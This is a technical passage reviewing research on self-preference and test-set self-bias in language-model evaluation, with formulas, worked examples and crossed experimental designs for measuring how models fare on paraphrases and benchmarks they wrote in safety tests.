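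A simple calculation suggests that repeated misreading is a greater danger than favouritism. Suppose 90% of the candidates are valid, the other 10% have drifted, and the filter accepts 95% of the valid ones. If it also accepts half of the drifted candidates, they make up 5.5% of the final set. If favouritism raises that acceptance rate to 60%, their share rises only to 6.6%. If the filter repeats every misreading that caused the drift and accepts all the drifted candidates, their share is 10.5%.

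### Changing what the judge sees

The easiest precaution is to hide the author's identity from the judge. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The "own" label raised the average score by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, whoever had really made the selection, and the effect was in the same direction for all ten judges. The selection's true source had no measurable effect on the scores.

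If a model checks its paraphrases in the same conversation where it wrote them, they appear as its own earlier replies, which may well have the same effect as an "own" label. The same applies to a target model assessing the answer it has just given. An evaluator can start a fresh conversation for each check, leave out model names, and delete phrases in which an answer identifies its developer.

A judge may still recognise its own style after authorship labels are removed. Panickssery and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the text to prevent this. Mahbub and Feng tried this on reading-comprehension answers, using synonyms and paraphrases. Roytburg and colleagues applied their quality control to the same set-up and found that two of the three judges had no self-preference to remove. For safety labels, paraphrasing may also introduce more error than it removes. *Guarding the Meaning* showed that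 guard models such as Llama Guard change some of their verdicts when only the wording of an answer changes, and a paraphraser might also soften the harmful part.

Another approach is to break the judgment into parts. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A safety judge sees one answer at a time, so it could instead be asked a series of narrow questions, such as whether the answer refuses and whether it gives steps that someone could follow. It is probably better to ask these in a single request. In PRIMEAPE, judges that had to explain their verdicts agreed less with people when each criterion had its own request, scoring 3 points lower on a 100-point measure of accuracy.

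Asking the judge to reason before it decides is a less reliable way to reduce self-preference. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues reported a reduction, but with Roytburg and colleagues' control the results were mixed, and the bias of Qwen models seemed to grow.

An evaluator who has some human labels can also estimate the bias and subtract it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend. For safety labels, the sample for human review has to include answers the judge called safe, because a lenient judge labels some unsafe answers as safe. The sample also has to be large. If 5% of the answers are unsafe and a related judge misses a quarter of them, only about 1.3% of its "safe" labels are wrong, and a random sample of 200 would contain two or three of the mistakes. If a model from another family first relabeled the "safe" answers and people reviewed only the ones it flagged, they would find more of the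 mistakes for the same effort, but not those that both judges make.

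## When a model is tested on inputs it wrote

In *OpenSafeIntent*, GPT-5.4 wrote the paraphrases and was also one of the 20 models that answered them. Suppose it gave unsafe answers to 20% of its own paraphrases, but would have given them to 25% of another model's paraphrases of the same requests. A judge that labeled every answer correctly would report 20%. GPT-5.4 would still look safer than it should compared with the other models, because it was the only one tested on its own wording.

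Test-set self-bias is the advantage a model has on test inputs that it wrote or reworded. It changes the model's answers, so it can appear even in a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Self-preference bias instead changes the label that a judge gives to an answer.

### Benchmarks that models write for themselves

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured how much better models do on their own benchmarks. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a benchmark in mathematics and another in language understanding, and all seven took every benchmark. Raw scores would be misleading because some models write easier questions than others. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy $A$ on a benchmark $D$ by the average accuracy of $K$ reference models on the same benchmark:

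$$R(M, D) = \frac{A(M, D)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A(M_k, D)}.$$

A model's self-bias is its relative performance on the benchmark it wrote, minus its relative performance on a human-written one:

$$B(M) = R(M, D_M) - R(M, D_{\text{human}}).$$

If a model answers 77% of its own questions correctly and the reference models average 70% on them, its relative performance is 1.10. If it scores 55% on the human benchmark, where the average is 50%, its relative performance is also 1.10, so the model has no self-bias.

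On average, the self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These are differences between ratios, not percentage points. For models that all answer about 70% of questions correctly, they correspond to gains of roughly 8.6 and 4.7 points. (The seven models were also the reference models, so a model's gain raises the average it is divided by, and the conversion allows for this.)

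Some of the models had probably seen the human benchmarks in training. This inflates their scores on those benchmarks and makes their self-bias look too low. The averages are less affected because the seven models' relative performances on the human benchmark must average 1, so if one model's figure is too high, the others' are too low by the same total.

Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible sources of the bias separately.

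| Source | What the model contributed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The answer key for human-written questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Question domain | The questions, which OpenAI's o3-mini then reworded and labelled | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Style | The wording of human-written questions with human labels | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Total self-bias | Questions, wording and answer key | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

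The three parts add up to more than the total, so they overlap. The paper's figures for style's share of the bias, 15% in mathematics and 9% in language understanding, are percentages of that larger sum.

Labels have the largest effect because a model that gets a question wrong tends to make the same mistake when it writes the answer key. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$. The chance that it matches its own label is $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. Averaged over $T$ models, this exceeds the average over all pairings of a labeller and an answerer by

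$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_y \big(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\big)^2,$$

which is never negative. If one of two models always answers A and the other always answers B, each agrees with its own key every time, while the average over all four pairings is 50%. A safety test has no answer key of this kind. Its nearest equivalent is a judge that shares the target's blind spots.

### The effect of paraphrasing alone

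The style figures are the closest to a paraphrase test, since each model reworded questions people had written and then answered them. With the same conversion, the gain is about 1.7 percentage points in mathematics (0.0205) and about 0.5 points in language understanding (0.0061).

Yuan and colleagues give no margin of error for these two figures. Their default of 50 questions per subject would make 350 questions in mathematics and 650 in language understanding. If rewording switches a model's answer between right and wrong on 15% of questions, the average over seven models has a standard error of very roughly 0.8 points in mathematics and 0.6 in language understanding. The mathematics result would then be suggestive, and the language understanding result could easily be chance.

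The paraphrasing prompt also included the correct answer and told the model to understand it before rewording the question. The model could have added a hint to the answer that it would be more likely to notice than other models would be. Harmful requests have no correct answer, so this part of the effect, if there is any, would not appear when a model paraphrases them.

An experiment that was not designed to test this offers weak support. Arora and colleagues had Llama 2 paraphrase prompts in six demographic styles. Compared with the original wording, Llama 2's score fell by an average of 1.3 points and Mistral's by 1.8. The half-point difference is in the expected direction, but Llama 2 may simply be less sensitive to rewording, which the experiment can't rule out because only one model wrote the paraphrases.

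### Sharing the writing among several models

*SILENCER* also proposes a remedy in which the models exchange topic lists before writing questions, reword one another's questions, and look at one another's answers before settling the answer key. The method then combines questions from all the writers into one benchmark. The table shows the self-bias that remained. The starting values differ slightly from the earlier totals because Yuan and colleagues here averaged over many random choices of writers and reference models from a pool of 16.

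| Method | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model writes alone | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.1102 |
| Models reword one another's questions | 0.1074 | 0.0759 | 0.1107 |
| All three exchanges | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.0934 |
| All three, combined in equal shares | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.0178 |
| All three, combined in weighted shares | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.0053 |

Having models reword one another's questions reduced the bias by 0.013 in mathematics and 0.004 in language understanding, somewhat less than the 0.0205 and 0.0061 attributed to style. It had no useful effect on the bias in common sense. Because the method picks each rewriter at random from all the writers, a model still rewords some of its own questions.

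Most of the reduction came from combining the benchmarks, and simple arithmetic explains it. Relative performances average 1 over the reference models, so if the writer gains $b$ on its own questions, the others must lose $b$ between them. Suppose the other 15 models in the pool share the loss equally. In a benchmark with equal shares from $T$ writers, each writer's remaining advantage is

$$\frac{b}{T}\Big(1-\frac{T-1}{15}\Big).$$

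With $b = 0.1002$, this gives 0.029 for three writers, 0.015 for five and 0.009 for seven. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031, 0.015 and 0.008.

Combining the benchmarks therefore balances the advantages among the writers but doesn't remove them. A model that wrote none of the questions still loses $b/15$ on every part of the benchmark. With seven writers, it remains about 0.015 behind an equally good model that wrote a seventh of the questions. If a model's own wording helps it at all, an evaluator who divides the paraphrasing among four target models and later adds a fifth would put the fifth at a similar disadvantage.

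The weighted version starts with equal shares and compares the model scores on each writer's questions with the scores on the combined benchmark. It gives a larger share to writers whose results agree more closely, then repeats the comparison until the shares settle. With seven writers, this cut the self-bias from 0.008 to 0.005, but with three it made almost no difference (0.031 to 0.030). In mathematics, the full method also raised the correlation with model scores on the human benchmark to 0.94, from 0.79 when each model wrote alone. But agreement with the majority is only a stand-in for accuracy, so the weighting could reward an error that most writers share.

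### Translating self-written texts

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation, which has no single right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models then translated every text into English.

Xu and colleagues measure bias in ranks, where 1 is best. If $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$ in the test that model $o$ produced, and there are $n$ models, then

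$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{i,o}.$$

A negative value means that a model ranks higher in its own test than in the others' tests. At −0.25, for example, it ranks a quarter of a place higher. The baseline is the other models' tests, which may have their own biases, rather than a known true ranking.

Two conditions were meant to separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of judging the translations. In one, MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric unrelated to the three models, scored the translations. In the other, the models judged translations of texts that people had written.

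| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts, outside metric scored | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the texts and judged | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

An advantage remained with an outside scorer, though it was smaller than the judging bias, and Claude's was small enough that it could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because models that both wrote and judged had a larger bias than those that only wrote. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, doing both produced less bias than judging alone. These two conditions are not strictly comparable because the human texts differed from the models' texts, but the evidence for compounding is still weaker than the conclusion suggests.

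#### Repetitive texts

Part of the advantage came from the choice of content. In the main experiment, the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, which led them to write texts they could translate well. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without a reference, its error score on the translation metric was 8.49, compared with 2.73 when it also wrote the reference. A paraphraser has less freedom to choose content because the seed prompt fixes it.

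The models still favoured themselves when they wrote only the texts. To look for a cause, Xu and colleagues measured how much each model repeats itself. Their measure, chrF@K, builds on chrF, which scores the overlap of short runs of characters between two texts. For each text $s$, it averages the $K$ highest scores against the texts of some model $B$:

$$\text{chrF@}K(s,B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{chrF}_k,$$

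with $K = 5$. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 against its own other texts, but 32.3 against Gemini's and 31.6 against Claude's, even though each text had a different assigned topic. The other two models showed the same pattern.

Some of this repetition was a malfunction. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, the same word or phrase recurred many times, sometimes dozens of times in a row. Gemini removed this repetition slightly more often than the other two models did when translating these texts. That gives it an advantage on its own texts, but matters little for English paraphrases, where models rarely malfunction this way.

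Choosing less repetitive texts reduced the bias. From each set of 200 texts, Xu and colleagues took the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 at random. With the outside metric, the bias was as follows.

| Selection | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

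Choosing the least similar texts instead of a random selection removed less than a fifth of the bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1, and it required discarding three quarters of the texts. When the models also acted as judges, choosing this way made no clear difference for GPT-4.1. Diverse paraphrases are useful for other reasons, but they are unlikely to remove most of the self-bias.

#### Texts in English

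The bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. With the outside metric, it was +0.02 for Gemini, +0.05 for GPT-4.1 and −0.08 for Claude. The three models' English texts also had similar vocabulary diversity, and each model's texts were no longer consistently closest to its other texts. Reversing the direction of translation also changes the output language, so writing in English may not account for all of the difference.

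In a second experiment, the models wrote open-ended chatbot prompts, answered one another's prompts and judged the answers. In English, the bias was close to zero for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (+0.005). For GPT-4.1 it was −0.205, about the same as in Bemba (−0.218). The English figure for GPT-4.1 includes its bias as a judge, so it may have had no advantage in answering its own prompts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume English tests are free of self-bias.

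Low measured bias can also result from a test that is too easy. In a Chinese-to-English comparison, all three models' translations scored between 5.998 and 6.000 out of 6 on Gemini's benchmark, so no model could show a measurable advantage. Likewise, a target that refuses nearly every harmful prompt would show little self-bias in its unsafe rate, however much prompts in its own wording affected it.

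Xu and colleagues suggest having a second model reword the texts to remove the original model's habits, but they did not test this. They note that the rewording could introduce the second model's habits instead.

### Studies that found no advantage

In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models write puzzles about flawed passages, such as finding the sentence that contradicts the rest of a paragraph. One copy of a model wrote the puzzle, another checked it and a third tried to solve it. If the solver succeeded, the writer made the puzzle harder and the process repeated, up to a limit. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each produced 700 puzzles, and 12 models attempted all of them.

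Yoa and colleagues' Bias Index is the average accuracy of models from the puzzle writer's family minus the average accuracy of all other models. It was −0.53 percentage points for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, +2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for Llama. On each family's puzzles, the most accurate model came from a different family. They conclude that models have no systematic advantage on puzzles from their own family.

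The index is hard to rely on. It mixes self-bias with ability, because a family of strong models would score above the rest whichever model wrote the puzzles. Applying the formula to all 12 models also doesn't reproduce the published values. For GPT, it gives about +13.9 points, largely because one Gemini and one Claude model did very badly on every set.

The final puzzles are also an unfair test of the writer because the procedure favored puzzles that a copy of the writer had failed to solve, which would offset any advantage from familiar wording. The first versions, from before the puzzles were made harder, avoid most of this problem. Each of the four writers took all four sets, so comparing only their scores separates self-bias from ability and difficulty. On the first versions, they averaged 89.5% on their own puzzles and 87.9% on one another's, an advantage of 1.6 points. On the final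 versions, they did 0.5 points worse on their own. The 1.6 points could come from wording, shared errors in the answer key, or both, so the study is compatible with a small style advantage but does not establish one.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a safety test. Its benchmark has 407 questions that mention the user's sex, race or religion, such as a male or female founder asking for an email that proposes how to split a company's shares. A judge model looks for unjustified differences between the answers to questions that differ only in that detail. A search procedure repeatedly rewrote the questions to provoke more biased answers from one of six models, and people checked the final set.

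Nine newer models then answered the questions. Staab and colleagues found no significant difference in biased answers between questions from a model's own family and questions from other families. The models' scores also varied little from one family's questions to another's.

This is reassuring about the search procedure, but it is little evidence of whether a model benefits from its own wording. GPT-5-mini wrote all the questions, and the "families" seem to refer to the models whose answers guided the search. So the result suggests that questions tuned to provoke Claude 3 Haiku do not affect a newer Claude model more than they affect other models. Staab and colleagues would have needed a second model to write questions to test for a wording advantage. GPT-5, the larger version of GPT-5-mini, had the lowest bias score on questions about sex, but Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest on race and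 religion.

An older example also shows no visible advantage for the model that wrote the questions. In *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) had GPT-3.5 write questions about invented terms to see whether models would admit that they didn't know them. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to 5.72% of these questions and Llama 2 70B to 5.64%. However, the comparison doesn't control for ability, and both models did so badly that an advantage would have been hard to see.

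### Familiar phrasing

A model might do better on its own wording simply because the wording is familiar. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tried to avoid this by never having a model answer its own paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B each reworded about 600 school science questions from the ARC benchmark for the other to answer. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points on the easy questions and 7 on the hard ones, and Mistral's fell by 10 and 6.

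The experiment did not test either model on its own paraphrases, so these drops do not show how much worse a model does on another model's wording than on its own. The models might have lost just as much on their own paraphrases. They may have memorised the original questions, and some paraphrases changed the meaning, which the automatic checks could not catch because they covered only length and whether the text had changed. If the style advantage is about as large as in *SILENCER*, it would explain only a small part of a drop of 6 to 10 points.

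Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, provide better evidence that familiarity matters, because they controlled the models' training text. They trained English models on a large collection of web text and Spanish models on a translation of it. They also trained a second English model on text translated into Spanish and back, which had the same content in different words. The tests were multiple-choice, and a model's answer was the option whose exact wording it assigned the highest probability.

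On one multiple-choice science test, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%, although both were trained on the same material. When the models had to write their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. This suggests that much of the original gap came from differences in the probability each model assigned to the wording of the options.

Janeiro and colleagues then replaced each correct option with whichever of its paraphrases the model found most probable. Accuracy on the science questions rose by about 8 points for the smallest models and 14 for the larger ones. These gains overstate the effect of familiarity, because the correct option got the best of several scores while each wrong option got only one, so even random variation between paraphrases would have raised accuracy. Their proposed scoring method is fairer because it uses the best-scoring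 paraphrase of every option. In the comparisons they highlight, this reduced gaps of more than 2 points between the matched models to less than 1.

The study supports the idea that familiar wording can raise a model's score without any difference in knowledge. It applies less directly to paraphrased prompts, because Janeiro and colleagues reworded the answer options, not the questions. Safety tests also have the target model write its own answer, and the gap in their science test disappeared when models did that.

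### What to expect in a safety test

If familiar wording has any effect on a mathematics question, it should help, because understanding the question better makes a right answer more likely. On a harmful request, better understanding could make the target more likely to recognise the harm and refuse, but it could also make the target's answer more useful to the person asking if it doesn't refuse.

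Let $h$ be the chance that the target refuses a harmful request, and $g$ the chance that its answer is usable if it doesn't refuse. The unsafe rate is

$$u = (1-h)\,g.$$

If the target's own wording changes these by small amounts $\Delta h$ and $\Delta g$, the unsafe rate changes by about

$$\Delta u \approx (1-h)\,\Delta g - g\,\Delta h.$$

A target that refuses 90% of harmful requests and gives usable help in 60% of its other answers would have an unsafe rate of 6%. If prompts in its own wording raise both figures by two points, the unsafe rate falls to about 5%. For a target that refuses only 30%, the same two changes leave the unsafe rate at about 42%. So for a model trained to refuse most harmful requests, the effect on refusals matters much more than the effect on the quality of its help.

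Testing a model on paraphrases it wrote could raise or lower its refusal rate. The rate could rise if the developer used related models to write prompts for safety training, because the model would then have been trained to refuse requests phrased like its own paraphrases. But the model may also choose wording that it doesn't treat as harmful and then comply with it when tested, which would lower the rate. Self-recognition probably has little effect, since models are poor at recognising their own writing when they see one text at a time.

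The paraphraser's refusals can also distort the results. When one model is both paraphraser and target, the seeds it refuses to reword are likely to be ones it would also refuse to answer. Losing them raises its measured unsafe rate, so it can appear less safe on its own paraphrases even if the wording has no effect. Comparing paraphrasers only on seeds that all of them reworded avoids this problem.

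None of these experiments compares how often a model refuses its own paraphrases with how often it refuses another model's paraphrases of the same harmful requests. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the indirect questions, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote, exposed fewer new unsafe seeds when DeepSeek-V3 was the target than when GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro was. This could be because a model recognises harm more easily in its own wording. But DeepSeek-V3's figure is based on only four seeds, and the model was also less affected than the other two by the forms it had not written.

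The size of the effect is just as uncertain. If the 1.7-point gain in mathematics carried over directly as extra safe answers, a true unsafe rate of 5% would appear as 3.3%. But for a model that gets 30% of questions wrong, the same gain removes about 6% of its errors. If unsafe answers fell by that proportion instead, 5% would appear as 4.7%. A 1.7-point drop could reverse the order of two similar models, while a 0.3-point drop would be too small for most tests to detect.

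Also testing the model on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects would help explain any difference an evaluator finds. If a model understands its own wording better, it should refuse more of the harmful paraphrases and fewer of the harmless ones. If its own wording only makes it more or less cautious, it should refuse more of both kinds or fewer of both.

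## Separating the roles and measuring the bias

To measure test-set self-bias in a safety test, an evaluator can use a crossed design, in which each of several models paraphrases the same seed prompts and then answers every model's paraphrases, including its own. Judges from several model families then label all the answers.

### The crossed design

For seed $s$, target $t$ and paraphraser $p$, a simple model of the expected unsafe rate is

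$$\mathbb{E}[y_{stp}] = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_t + \gamma_p + \delta\,[t=p].$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_s$ is the effect of the seed and $\beta_t$ is the effect of the target. The paraphraser effect $\gamma_p$ is how much one paraphraser's wording raises or lowers the rate for every target, for instance by softening requests. The own-text effect $\delta$ applies only when the target wrote the paraphrase. If $\delta$ is negative, models look safer on their own wording.

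Take an invented example with two models, A and B.

| | A's paraphrases | B's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Target A, unsafe answers | 8% | 12% |
| Target B, unsafe answers | 15% | 13% |

Target A does 4 points better on its own paraphrases than on B's, but some of that could come from A writing milder prompts. Comparing the two targets on A's paraphrases gives 8% against 15%, but A may simply be the safer model. The own-text effect is what remains once both explanations cancel:

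$$\delta = \frac{8 + 13 - 12 - 15}{2} = -3 \text{ points}.$$

Each target and each paraphraser appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their effects cancel. The seed effects also cancel if all four cells use the same seeds.

An evaluator using only A's paraphrases would have reported rates of 8% for A and 15% for B, and concluded that A was nearly twice as safe. An evaluator using only B's paraphrases would have reported 12% for A and 13% for B, and concluded that the models were about equally safe. Averaged over both sets of paraphrases, the rates are 10% and 14%, a gap of 4 points. Each evaluator's gap would have been wrong by 3 points in favour of the model that wrote the paraphrases, and neither could have found the error in their own data.

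Testing every paraphraser with every target need not require more answers. If four models each paraphrase 370 seed prompts once and all four answer every paraphrase, they produce 5,920 answers. Using a single paraphraser to write four paraphrases per seed for four targets produces the same number.

Two models are the minimum, but the average of −3 points could combine different effects for A and B, and separating them requires a third source of wording. Suppose that on human-written versions of the same seeds, A gives unsafe answers 13% of the time and B 18%. A's own-text effect is then $(8-13)-(15-18) = -2$ points, and B's is $(13-18)-(12-13) = -4$. Here each target is the control for the other's wording, but a third target that wrote none of the prompts would also work.

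Results may still be erratic when there are only a few models. In the puzzle experiment by Yoa and colleagues, four models wrote puzzles and answered one another's, so the simple model above can predict each writer's accuracy on its own puzzles from the other cells. On the first versions of the puzzles, all four writers beat the prediction, by between 0.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 2.7 points (Llama 3.3 70B). On the final versions, GPT-4o beat it by 4.8 points and the other three fell short. But GPT-4o did unusually badly on Llama's puzzles, scoring 44% where Gemini and Claude scored 58% and 56%. That one score lowers the prediction for GPT-4o and so makes its result on its own puzzles look better.

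### When the items differ in difficulty

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, showed what can go wrong without crossing. Their models judged rather than answered, but the arithmetic is the same. Three models generated 1,000 pairs of customer-service transcripts. In each pair, the agent had instructions to perform better in one transcript than in the other. Twenty-five models, including the three generators, then scored every transcript. An evaluator was right about a pair if it gave the better transcript the higher score.

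The last column below applies the same split to the average of all 25 evaluators.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on its own pairs | Accuracy on other pairs | Gap | Average evaluator's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.5% | 77.4% | +9.1 | +7.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.3% | 68.9% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| nemotron-lightning-3.5 | 52.1% | 67.8% | −15.7 | −7.6 |

The raw gaps suggest that gpt-oss-120b has an advantage on its own transcripts and that nemotron has a large disadvantage on its own. However, only one generator handled each combination of task and scoring criterion, so the three sets of pairs differed in difficulty. For most evaluators, gpt-oss-120b's pairs were easy and nemotron's were hard. Chang and colleagues conclude that the gaps mainly reflect this difference in difficulty.

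The remaining 8 of nemotron's 16 points are probably not bias either. The evaluators ranked just above and below it, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, generated none of the pairs, yet they did 18 and 19 points worse on nemotron's pairs than on the rest. Hard pairs lower weak evaluators' scores more than strong evaluators' scores, so subtracting the average for all 25 evaluators corrects too little for the weak ones. The same problem would arise in a safety test whose targets have very different unsafe rates. Whoever runs the test can reduce it by fitting the statistical model to log-odds instead of percentages, or by comparing each target with others that have similar unsafe rates.

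The check also misses the advantage a model gains from filtering the data it is tested on. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b had filtered the dataset by discarding pairs on which they disagreed with the intended answer, which favours them on all the remaining pairs, whatever their source. A target model that is also the equivalence filter could gain similarly, by keeping the paraphrases whose harmful intent it recognises and then refusing them.

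### Adding the judges

Suppose a judge from A's family misses a quarter of A's unsafe answers in the invented example. A's rates fall from 8% and 12% to 6% and 9%, while B's stay the same. The own-text effect barely changes, from −3 to −2.5 points, because the leniency applies to both of A's cells. But the average gap between the targets grows from 4 points to 6.5. A crossed set of paraphrases therefore does little to protect comparisons between targets from a biased judge. Protecting those comparisons requires judges from different families to label the same stored answers, but no new answers from the targets.

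In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied the target, the judge and the auditor, which writes the user's side of a test conversation. They used eight Norwegian scenarios and Qwen3.5 models of several sizes, some with their refusal behaviour removed. The target had the largest effect on the score, with a partial $\eta^2$ of 0.52 (the share of variance that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside). The figure was 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Adding GPT-5 as an auditor and judge raised the auditor's figure to 0.39 and lowered the judge's to 0.18.

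They argue that judges mostly disagree about how high scores should be, and that this disagreement largely cancels when targets are compared, while a different auditor changes the comparison itself. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the disagreement cancels. An auditor has far more freedom than a paraphraser, so changing the paraphraser should matter less. Because all the targets and all the auditors except GPT-5 were Qwen models, the experiment cannot isolate an own-text effect.

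### Cheaper designs

An evaluator who can't afford a crossed test can still remove some of the overlap between roles.

| Design | What it controls | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser is not a target | A target's advantage on its own text | An advantage for the paraphraser's relatives, or for a target that its style happens to suit |
| Judge from an outside vendor | Leniency towards the judge's own family | Errors the judge shares with the targets, and any own-text effect |
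| Human-written anchor paraphrases | Wording habits that models share | The habits of a few writers, and large random error in a small set |
| Rewording by rules or translation software | The style of a particular chat model | Narrow variety and changes of meaning |
| Several paraphrasers pooled | Part of each writer's advantage | A disadvantage for targets that wrote nothing |

Keeping the paraphrasers out of the set of targets, as Chataigner and colleagues did, and using a judge from a company that made none of the targets, as Zhou and colleagues did, takes almost no extra work. Doing both removes the most direct forms of self-bias but does not show how large the bias would have been. Pooling, which produced most of the improvement in *SILENCER*, does not show this either unless the evaluator reports each paraphraser's results separately.

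Translation software may not be independent of the models being tested. Zhou and colleagues used Google Translate for back-translation, and two of their five target models were Google's Gemini models. Simple rules, such as replacing words with synonyms from a list, avoid this problem but cannot produce the range of sentence structures that a paraphrase test needs.

Human anchors are the most informative of these options because every target can answer them and no target wrote them. If the gap between two targets is the same on human and model paraphrases, the paraphraser has probably not favoured either. But the set has to be fairly large. With unsafe rates near 10% and a correlation of 0.6 between verdicts on two wordings of a seed, the standard error of this comparison would be nearly 6 percentage points with 50 anchors and 2.3 with 300.

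### Different vendors, similar models

Using models from different companies makes the roles more independent, but perhaps not by much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might converge on them too. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about 2 points, while each additional standard deviation of accuracy in either model raised it by more than 5. Two strong models from different companies can therefore agree more often when both are wrong than two weak models from the same company.

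Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same among judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that each had 100 human labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of paraphrases, the nine judges were worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

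independent ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Ambiguous items explain part of the correlation, since Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth only four to six independent ones. Safety labels could behave differently, but a unanimous panel is clearly weaker evidence than its size suggests.

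The evidence on writing habits is more disputed than those results, which concern errors of judgment. Schaeffer and colleagues found in their own sample that models preferred to compare time to a river. When they reanalysed metaphors that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models, the preference was even stronger, at 90.2%. But the comparison is also a human cliché, so some of this preference may not be specific to models.

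If models A and B write almost alike, a crossed test will understate the advantage of familiar wording. A's prompts will be nearly as familiar to B as B's own, so the own-text effect will be close to zero even if both models refuse model-written prompts more readily than human-written ones. Only a comparison with the human anchors can detect that difference.

### How many seeds

For one paraphrase per cell and the rates in the invented example, the standard error of the own-text effect is approximately

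$$\sqrt{\frac{0.105\,(1-\rho)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of seeds and $\rho$ is the correlation between a target's verdicts on two wordings of the same seed. With independent verdicts, an evaluator would need about 910 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. With $\rho = 0.6$, roughly the value in Zhou and colleagues' data, about 370 would do, because comparing wordings of the same seed removes much of the noise. A 1-point effect would take about 3,300. *SILENCER*'s results on mathematics suggest an effect below 2 points, so many safety tests would be too small to find it, and a non-significant result would not mean that there was none.

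A simple way to get a confidence interval is to resample by seed. The evaluator draws $N$ seeds at random with replacement, keeps all the verdicts on each drawn seed together, and recalculates the effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual answers would ignore the correlation within seeds, which would usually make the interval too wide for the own-text effect and too narrow for a target's average unsafe rate.

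This interval accounts only for the choice of seeds, not for how the result might change with other targets, paraphrasers or judges. A handful of models is too few to estimate that. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated how reliably safety scores separated five models across different benchmarks and software set-ups. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but resampling the models gave an interval from 0 to 0.88.

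Adding seeds also doesn't reduce the error introduced by the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges label 141 answers to AILuminate prompts. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the estimated safety score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Using three judges and three wordings of the judge's instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The judge seems to matter more here than in Gautam and colleagues' argument because Messing was estimating the level of the score, where strictness has its full effect, whereas they were concerned with gaps between targets.

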